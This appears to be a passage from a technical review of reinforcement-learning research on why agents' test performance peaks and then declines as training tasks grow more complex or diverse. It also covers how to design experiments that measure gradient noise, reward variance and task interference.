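The result shows that learning did not require a more accurate baseline, but the baseline already had little error. At a success rate of 50%, the average of 63 other attempts has a variance of only 0.004, compared with 0.25 for a single reward. With the full groups of 256, each update also averaged four times as many attempts, which reduces other kinds of gradient noise. The experiment is therefore evidence against baseline error as the cause of a stall in GRPO, but not against gradient noise in general.

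In a further experiment, training only on problems that the model had failed in all 128 initial attempts made it much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the training set with easy problems largely prevented this, although performance on the hard ones was slightly lower. Raising the complexity of every task at once may cause similar harm by removing the easy tasks.

### Learning what tasks share but not what each requires

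An agent can also stall because it learns a general strategy and fails to specialise. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that train on many tasks so that they can adapt to a new one with a single update. In one task, the agent moves a point to a goal on a flat surface. The researchers varied the range from which they drew each goal coordinate and trained five agents per range.

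| Range of each goal coordinate | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers argue that agents trained on too wide a range of tasks cannot specialise in the one they face, even with more updates. Missing rewards cannot be the cause of the stall, because the agent receives a reward at every step based on its distance from the goal. Noisy rewards might be, because for an agent that stays at the starting point, making the range four times as wide multiplies the variance in returns between goals by 16. However, the researchers did not measure gradient noise. Choosing goals with a learned curriculum made training more stable in this task but made little difference for a simulated walking robot, whose training was already stable with every range.

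The most detailed evidence comes from Banyan, a simulated world that Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built to study agents that keep training as their tasks change. The agent moves around a small grid, picks up objects and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the grid and the goal but not the recipe. The researchers can vary three aspects of the tasks independently:

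- the *layout*, which determines the walls and where the objects start;
- the *object assignment*, which determines the objects that fill each place in a recipe;
- the *topology*, which determines the structure of the recipe, including the number of steps and how they depend on one another.

The rules for combining objects stay the same throughout. A new layout or object assignment can still require the same sequence of subtasks, but a new topology requires a new one.

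The agent trains on a series of task distributions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. Seth and colleagues measure two kinds of transfer, where S is the success rate:

forward transfer gap = S at the start of *d*ᵢ − S at the end of *d*ᵢ₋₁

backward transfer = S on *d*ᵢ after later training − S on *d*ᵢ at the end of its own training

If an agent finishes one distribution with a success rate of 0.8 and starts the next at 0.3, the forward gap is −0.5. A gap near zero means that the agent's skill carried over. Like the generalisation gap, the forward gap must be read alongside the success rates.

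When the distribution changed only once, the forward gap moved towards zero as the researchers increased the number of layouts, object assignments or topologies in *d*₁. This happened with both PPO and PQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. Backward transfer also improved, but only with more topologies. In a continuous control task, raising the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 moved the forward gap from about −0.95 to −0.5 and backward transfer from about −0.8 to zero.

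The researchers then trained PPO agents on ten distributions in a row, for 100 million steps on each. Each distribution had *n* layouts and *n* topologies.

| Diversity (*n*) | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the end of the tenth distribution | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The agent with the most diverse training (*n* = 256) started better, with a success rate of about 0.77 at the end of the first distribution, compared with 0.69 for the less diverse agent (*n* = 16). The less diverse agent then kept improving, while the more diverse one barely improved after the third distribution. The more diverse agent was still learning, however, with larger gains on old tasks than on new ones. Its success rate on the first distribution rose to 0.93 by the end of the sequence, although it had not practised those tasks since the first phase.

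Seth and colleagues tested several explanations for this plateau, changing one component at a time.

| Possible cause | Change | Result with the most diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too small | 16 combinations of memory and output-network sizes | Least learning over the sequence at every size |
| The network has lost plasticity, its ability to learn from new data | Regularly replace the least useful units | Plateau remained |
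| The agent trains on only one distribution at a time | Add practice on earlier distributions | Plateau remained |
| Distributions interfere in the shared output layer | Give each distribution its own output layer | Plateau remained, and the gains on old tasks disappeared |
| The recurrent memory is unsuitable | Use a Transformer instead | Plateau remained |

A similar plateau appeared in Kinetix, a physics-based control environment. These results make it unlikely that network size, lost plasticity or network type is the sole cause of the stall, although a combination of causes could still be responsible. Using separate output layers does not rule out interference, because all the distributions still shared the rest of the network.

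The researchers suggest instead that updates improve what the agent knows about all the distributions to the detriment of what is specific to the current one. The features it learns early may shape everything it learns later. They leave this hypothesis to future work. Their explanation does not involve reward variance, but they did not measure gradient noise, so the experiment does not rule out reward variance as a cause. They found that with PQN, more diverse training on *d*₁ reduced value-prediction errors at the start of *d*₂. This suggests that diversity does not always make critics less accurate, but the result covers only one change of distribution.

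Too little practice on each task may also have caused the stall. Episodes last at most 256 steps, and one in six uses a recipe of the greatest depth. If every episode ran to full length, the agent would make about 250 attempts at each combination of layout and deepest recipe with *n* = 16, but only about one with *n* = 256. Successful episodes end early, so the actual numbers would be higher. The more diverse agent's early lead shows that shared skills help as well as repetition. But learning the details of 256 new topologies may take longer than 100 million steps, and the researchers did not try longer phases.

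Banyan supports the general idea behind the fourth premise, that too much diversity can do more harm than good, but it does not show that noisy rewards cause the harm. The decline in Banyan is in success on tasks the agent is currently practising, whereas the decline in Powderworld is on unseen tasks.

### Training levels that stop resembling the test

The decline in Powderworld's Sand-Pushing task could occur because the training levels become less like the test levels, since the peak at eight training shapes is close to the five in the test levels. This explanation is inferred from Frans and Isola's settings, and they do not propose it themselves.

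The paper's own results show that a mismatch in the number of shapes is not enough to make performance fall. The test levels for Destroying also had five shapes, but performance kept rising as the training levels went up to 64. Performance on Path-Building, which had ten shapes in its test levels, did not decline either.

A mismatch between training and test levels could still matter more in Sand-Pushing. Shapes block the sand, so a crowded level may require different movements from a sparse one, while fire burns wood in much the same way on both. If mismatch is the cause, testing the same agents on more crowded levels should move the peak towards more training shapes.

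Mismatch is a weaker explanation for the other declines. Mehta and colleagues tested their agents on goals with coordinates from −2 to 2. The widest training range was the same as the test range, yet it had the fewest successful runs. Zhu and colleagues drew their 30 unseen environments at random from the full pool. A training set of 160 contains nearly all the rest of that pool, so it should represent the unseen environments at least as well as a set of 60, but the model trained on 160 did worse than the model trained on 60.

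## Measuring the turning point and finding its cause

The published curves rarely show which of these problems makes test performance peak and then fall. A better experiment would first check whether the peak is real, then record enough about training, and change enough conditions one at a time, to separate the possible causes.

### Designing the experiment

For tasks that come from a program, a basic protocol has five steps:

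1. Choose one property of the tasks, such as the number of obstacles, and vary it while keeping the rest of the generator fixed.
2. Draw one set of test tasks and use it for every agent.
3. Train agents at each setting, tuning the learning rate separately for each.
4. Plot performance on training and test tasks at several training budgets.
5. Repeat with enough random seeds to put an interval on the location of the peak.

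Tuning matters because noisier gradients call for smaller steps. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) show that, under a simple model of training, the best step size is proportional to 1/(1 + ν/B), where B is the batch size and ν is the *gradient noise scale*, a measure of noise relative to signal. If ν rises from B to 4B, the best step shrinks from a half to a fifth of its maximum. Frans and Isola used one learning rate throughout, so if crowded levels gave noisier gradients, overly large steps could have caused part of the decline in Sand-Pushing.

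Training scores fall whenever the tasks get harder, so a low score alone does not show that agents failed to learn. The researcher should also test every agent on new tasks from every setting. If agents trained with 8 shapes beat agents trained with 64 on new levels that contain 64 shapes, the agents trained with 64 failed to learn the kind of level they trained on, and a mismatch between training and test levels cannot explain their lower scores.

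Checkpoints from one long run can replace separate runs at several training budgets, which saves compute. This works only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run. If the learning rate decays to zero by the end, a checkpoint taken halfway is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length.

### How many runs

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot, with identical settings except for the seed. It splits the runs into two groups of five, and the groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016).

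Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs from the error rates a researcher will accept. For a common choice, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, the approximate formula is

runs per setting = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. If σ is 5 percentage points, a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs per setting and a difference of 2 points takes about 98.

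A small pilot can provide an estimate of σ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds, and bases its calculation on the difference between paired runs. Pairing runs by seed reduces the number needed only if runs that share a seed tend to give similar results. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that began with the same network and the same initial experience, so pairing would have saved them few runs. Their ordinary agent averaged 769 on a walking task, with a standard deviation of 350. By the formula, detecting a 10% difference on that task would take about 325 runs per setting.

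The few runs that never learned account for much of that spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It has less uncertainty than the median, which needed 50 to 100 runs for reliable comparisons on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Most studies in the field use 3 to 10 runs.

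The interquartile mean can hide a turning point, however. If greater complexity makes one run in five fail completely, the ordinary mean falls while the interquartile mean barely changes. Researchers should therefore also report the share of failed runs.

The test set also needs to be large enough. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent test problems and 2.2 with 500. Extra training runs would not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same problems.

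### A peak that disappears

The following scores are invented. A researcher trains five agents at each of four settings and tests them all on the same levels.

| Shapes in training | Test scores of the five runs | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58, 71, 64, 49, 63 | 61 | 51 to 71 |
| 8 | 75, 62, 70, 56, 77 | 68 | 57 to 79 |
| 16 | 66, 52, 73, 60, 64 | 63 | 53 to 73 |
| 32 | 54, 68, 61, 70, 57 | 62 | 53 to 71 |

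The data are compatible with no decline in performance beyond 8 shapes. The mean is highest at 8 shapes, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the 95% interval for the difference between 8 and 32 shapes runs from about −6 to 18. Even if all four settings were equally good, this much variation between runs would produce an average difference of about 7 points between the best and worst means, and the observed difference is also 7.

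The location of the peak needs its own interval, which the researcher can get by *bootstrapping*. A program draws five scores at random, with replacement, from the five at each setting, then recomputes the four means and records which is highest. It repeats this thousands of times. With these scores, the 8-shape setting would have the highest mean in a little over three-quarters of the draws. Each of the other settings would have the highest mean often enough that a 95% interval for the peak covers the whole range from 4 to 32. Even that interval is probably too narrow, since Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals understate the uncertainty when there are very few runs.

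The researcher would need about 28 runs per setting to detect a true 6-point decline. Training new agents at the lowest setting, the apparent peak and the highest setting would also help. The best of several noisy means is usually too high because of luck, and new runs remove that bias.

A proper repeat of the Sand-Pushing experiment is feasible. Thirty runs of four million steps at each of the eight original settings would take 960 million steps, fewer than training five Procgen agents for 200 million steps each. Checkpoints at one, two and four million steps would show whether the peak moves as training continues.

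### What to record during training

At each checkpoint, the researcher can freeze the policy, sample some training tasks and run it *m* times on each. For task *c*, R̄ is the mean return, *s*² is the sample variance of the returns and V̂ is the critic's prediction at the start. G is the true gradient, *g* is the gradient on a single task and tr(Σ) is the variance of a one-attempt gradient estimate, summed over all parameters.

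| Quantity | Estimate | Extra sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task reward variance, W | Average of *s*² over tasks | At least two attempts per task |
| Between-task reward variance | Variance of R̄ across tasks, minus W/*m* | None beyond the same attempts |
| Share of tasks with varied rewards | Share of tasks with *s*² > 0 | None with GRPO, repeated attempts with PPO |
| Critic error on a task | (R̄ − V̂)² − *s*²/*m* | Repeated attempts from one starting state |
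| Gradient noise scale, ν | tr(Σ) / ‖G‖² | Gradients from two batch sizes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of a batch | B‖G‖² / tr(Σ) = B/ν | None beyond the same gradients |
| Gradient similarity of tasks *i* and *j* | *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*ⱼ‖) | A separate set of attempts for each task |

The subtracted terms correct for chance variation in a finite sample. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, its true between-task variance is zero, but with eight attempts per task, the observed success rates would still have a variance of 0.25/8 ≈ 0.031. The same correction keeps chance variation from counting as critic error.

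Between-task variance has to be interpreted together with the critic's errors. If those errors rise with complexity, noise becomes a much more plausible explanation, but testing it still requires an experiment that reduces the errors.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of prompts whose attempts receive different rewards to measure how much of the training set can produce an update in GRPO. This share depends on the number of attempts per prompt, so a fair comparison uses the same group size at every setting. Researchers should also count groups in which every attempt fails separately from groups in which every attempt succeeds, because only a growing share of complete failures points to missing rewards. If the algorithm discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward, researchers need to count them before they are discarded.

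The noise scale also shows how far noise pushes the measured similarity towards zero. With B attempts at each task and independent errors, the observed similarity is approximately the true similarity divided by √((1 + νᵢ/B)(1 + νⱼ/B)). If both tasks have a noise scale of 1,000, then with 100 attempts at each, a true similarity of −0.5 shrinks to about −0.05. Researchers can check for this problem by splitting the attempts at one task in half and comparing the gradients from the two halves. If these barely resemble each other, a near-zero similarity between that task and another is not evidence that the tasks are unrelated.

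### The gradient noise scale

The noise scale is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. In the earlier lever example, where left was rewarded 60% of the time and right 40%, the gradient was 0.05 and the variance of one sample was 0.06. The noise scale is therefore 0.06/0.05² = 24 attempts. In the simple model of McCandlish and colleagues, an update from a batch of that size makes half as much progress as an update with the exact gradient.

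The true gradient is unknown, but the average squared length of an estimated gradient is ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to find both terms. Suppose the average squared length is 5 with batches of 64 and 1.25 with batches of 1,024. Then

tr(Σ) = (5 − 1.25) / (1/64 − 1/1,024) = 256

‖G‖² = (1,024 × 1.25 − 64 × 5) / (1,024 − 64) = 1

and the noise scale is 256. When several processors share a batch, the gradients before and after averaging across processors supply the two batch sizes at almost no extra cost. Because a ratio of noisy estimates is biased, McCandlish and colleagues average each part over many updates before dividing. With GRPO, each small batch has to contain whole groups, since attempts in one group share a baseline.

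The results should also report the noise, tr(Σ), and the squared gradient, ‖G‖², separately, because the noise scale can rise even when the noise falls. In the earlier example, where one lever always gives a reward and the other never does, tr(Σ) falls about sixfold when the success rate drops from 10% to 1%. ‖G‖² falls about 83-fold, so the noise scale rises from 7 to 97. A high noise scale at high complexity could therefore come from noisy rewards or from missing ones. Noisy rewards are the better explanation if tr(Σ) rises, and missing rewards are the better explanation if ‖G‖² collapses.

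The agents being compared also need similar performance and well-tuned learning rates. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale usually grows during training and depends on the learning rate. In two supervised tasks, cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 made the noise scale 16 times larger.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) measured average gradient noise scales of 1,000 to 20,000 frames for Atari games, 300,000 for one-against-one matches in the video game Dota 2 and 24 million for the full five-against-five game. The paper suggests that the full game's gradients may vary more because its situations are more diverse. The noise scale is only a rough guide to the largest useful batch, which for one-against-one Dota was about ten times larger. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) notes that the link between noise scale and useful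 batch size depends on strong assumptions. For agents that learn the values of actions instead of following a policy gradient, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the batch size predicted from the critic's gradients and the one that worked best.

The clearest evidence that complexity raises gradient noise comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or make a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps. They estimated the true gradient by averaging over about two million attempts.

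| Task | Noise scale at 5 steps | Noise scale at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 4,032 |

These figures are for the group baseline without division by the standard deviation. Wei and colleagues also show that the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true one is approximately *c*/√(1 + ν/B), where *c* is 1 for an unbiased method. For HalfCheetah with a batch of 1,024, this value falls from 0.94 at 5 steps to 0.45 at 200.

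The researchers gave the agent a single reward at the end of each episode, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The variance of such a reward cannot exceed 0.25, however long the episode. The much larger increase in the noise scale therefore cannot come from reward variance alone. It fits the earlier point that more decisions per episode add noise. Wei and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the upper bound on the noise grows in proportion to the number of steps.

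This supports the idea that complex tasks give noisier gradients, but it suggests that "reward variance" is the wrong name for the problem. It also does not explain a turning point, because the control experiments did not test transfer to different tasks. The measurements came from only one training run for each version of PPO.

### Putting complexity on an axis

The horizontal axis of the curve is harder to define than the vertical one. The shapes in a Powderworld level are easy to count, but doubling them from 4 to 8 may not add as much structure as doubling them from 32 to 64, where shapes overlap. The count also has no meaning outside Powderworld, so it can't be used to compare a level with 32 shapes to a three-step recipe in Banyan.

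Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, proposed a score that applies to any environment and requires no training:

1. Draw many policies by giving a network random parameters θ.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and record the returns.
3. Compute the entropy H(R) of all the returns together. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.
4. Compute the entropy H(R | θ) of each policy's own returns, and average it over the policies.

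*Policy information capacity*, or PIC, is the difference between the two:

PIC = H(R) − E[ H(R | θ) ]

PIC is high when different policies earn different returns and each policy earns much the same return every time. The formula resembles the split of reward variance into skill and luck, with whole policies in place of single actions. A task with high PIC should be easy, because the agent's behaviour strongly affects its reward.

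PIC gives as much credit for control over bad returns as for control over good ones. *Policy-optimal information capacity*, or POIC, therefore replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O. An episode counts as optimal with probability exp((R − R_max)/τ), where R_max is the best possible return and τ sets how quickly the probability falls below it. Then

POIC = H(O) − E[ H(O | θ) ]

Furuta and colleagues compared both scores with the average performance of many learning algorithms on 12 standard control tasks. The correlation with performance was 0.807 for POIC and 0.372 for the variance of returns. With only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for POIC's correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.94. The method also needs a lot of sampling, here 56 million episodes per task (56,000 random policies with 1,000 episodes each).

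*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, February 2026) tested the scores on tasks whose order of difficulty was already known. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target with either one rigid link or two, which are harder to control. Dense rewards depended on the distance to the target at every step. Sparse rewards were −1 at every step until the arm came within 5 centimetres of the target.

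| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 metre | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 metres | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links, 1.65 metres in total | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 metre | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 metres | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Sparse | Two links, 1.65 metres in total | 0.046 | 0.946 |

Both scores were wrong about the two-link arm, but in different ways. With dense rewards, PIC ranked it as the easiest of the three. POIC correctly ranked it as the hardest, but rated it as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones. When the researchers trained agents with a standard algorithm, the two-link arm took the longest to learn with dense rewards. With sparse rewards, the algorithm failed on it without an additional technique.

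Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random policies cover the wrong part of the search space. Good policies for the two-link arm are rare, so nearly all the sampled ones are bad, and comparing bad policies gives little information about how hard it is to find a good one. The scores also don't account for exploration and describe the task only at the start of training. The researchers propose repeating the measurement around the current policy as it learns, although this would make the score depend on the learning algorithm.

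For a turning-point experiment, the safest axis is still the generator's own setting. To track what else changes along it, the researcher can report the episode length at each setting and the success rates of a few fixed policies, such as a random one and one trained on simple levels. Measuring success rates reliably takes many attempts per task. If the success rates fall steeply along the axis, the experiment varies difficulty as well as complexity.

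### What each cause predicts

Once the peak is confirmed, changing one condition at a time can narrow down the cause. The table below combines the arguments and experiments covered so far, and no single study has tested it. Each entry gives the expected effect of a change on the decline in test performance at high complexity if only one cause were acting. Batch size is fixed in every column except the one for larger batches, so more attempts per task means fewer tasks per batch. In the larger-batch column, the agent makes more attempts per update, and the number of updates stays the same.

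| Cause of the decline | Larger batches | Baseline for each task | More attempts per task | Longer training | Larger model | More complex test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from differences in reward between tasks | Shrinks | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks | May shrink | No change |
| Noise from luck or long episodes | Shrinks | No change | No change | Shrinks | No change | No change |
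| Missing rewards | Shrinks if the agent ever succeeds | No change | Shrinks if the agent ever succeeds | Shrinks if the agent ever succeeds | May shrink | No change |
| Too little practice on each task | Shrinks a little | No change | No change | Shrinks | May shrink | No change |
| Interference between tasks | No change | No change | May shrink | No change | Shrinks | No change |
| Training tasks unlike the test tasks | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Peak moves to higher complexity |

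Training longer is the easiest change to make but the least informative, since four of the six causes would produce the same result. Using larger batches alone is only slightly more informative, because it reduces noise but also brings more successes and more practice.

Keeping the total number of attempts fixed does not solve this. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 64 to 4,096 problems per batch and eight attempts at each problem. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Up to 1,024 problems per batch, performance depended only on the total number of attempts. Over the same range, the length of the gradient fell almost in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as it should when noise dominates. Larger batches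 brought no gain per attempt even though the gradients were noisy, because they also meant fewer updates.

A more informative test gives the agent four times as many attempts and compares using them for larger batches with using them for more updates. In the model of McCandlish and colleagues, progress is roughly proportional to the number of updates divided by 1 + ν/B.

| Noise scale | Progress with batches four times as large | Progress with four times as many updates |
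|---|---|---|
| 4 times the original batch | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| A quarter of the original batch | 1.2 times | 4 times |

Both options help if noise limits learning, but larger batches help very little if the agent just needs more updates. The learning rate has to be tuned for each option. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same performance.

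Giving each task its own baseline tests whether the turning point comes from noise caused by differences between tasks. This test is useful only for algorithms such as PPO, since GRPO already has such a baseline. To test for noise from long episodes, the researcher can replace GRPO's group baseline with a critic that makes a new prediction at every step. On tasks in which a language model operated a computer terminal, Wei and colleagues found that PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but by at most 0.6 points with batches of 2,048. This fits the noise explanation, because the critic mattered less when more attempts averaged out the noise. However, every run had the same number of updates, so the agents with larger batches also had more practice.

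A critic can also bias the gradient. PPO relies partly on the critic's predictions of later rewards, and if those predictions are wrong, the average update points in the wrong direction. Larger batches reduce noise but not this bias. If larger batches don't help a PPO agent, the critic may still be the cause, and the researcher can check by reducing PPO's reliance on the critic's predictions.

Longer training should help whether the cause is missing rewards or too little practice. Making more attempts at each of fewer tasks can distinguish the two causes, because it reduces the number of silent groups without adding practice. This change should do little when silent groups are already rare. Li and colleagues, for example, found similar results with 8 attempts at each of 128 problems and 16 attempts at each of 64, after removing problems the model always or never solved and favouring those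 it solved about half the time.

Partial credit is another test for missing rewards. Liu and colleagues split hard mathematics problems into smaller questions and rewarded correct answers to them. Average accuracy was 65.86%, compared with 55.80% when only the final answer earned a reward. The smaller questions also show the model how to approach the problem, so the improvement may not come entirely from the extra rewards. A cleaner test would show both models the same smaller questions but reward only one model for answering them correctly.

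Training a larger model is a poor test for interference, because a larger model may also learn from less practice or find rewards more easily. Interference is the likely cause if gradient similarities between tasks become more negative as complexity rises, and removing the conflicting tasks restores performance on the others. The number of attempts at each remaining task has to stay the same when tasks are removed, because extra practice could also improve performance.

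Real declines may have several causes. If so, a single change will most likely produce a partial recovery, and the size of that recovery matters more than whether it occurs.

### What the main studies measured

None of the main studies combined a test of transfer with measurements of both reward variance and gradient noise.

| Study | What varied | Training budgets compared | Reward variance | Gradient noise | Gradient similarity |
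|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frans and Isola, Powderworld | Shapes per level | One | No | No | No |
| Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, Procgen | Number of levels | One | No | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, image-based puzzles and games | Number of environments | Two | No | No | Yes |
| Seth and colleagues, Banyan | Layouts, objects and recipes | One | No | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues, control tasks | Episode length and environment | One number of updates, several batch sizes | No | Yes | Only with the true gradient |

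Singh and Zheng's measurements of the average squared advantage come closest to filling the gap for Procgen, but they cover only changes in the number of levels.

Wei and colleagues measured noise directly, but their control tasks had no separate test set on which a turning point could appear. The Sand-Pushing experiment had such a test set, and adding the two-batch noise measurement to it would require little extra computation. This would show whether gradients become noisier around eight shapes, and whether the cause is rising noise or a vanishing signal.
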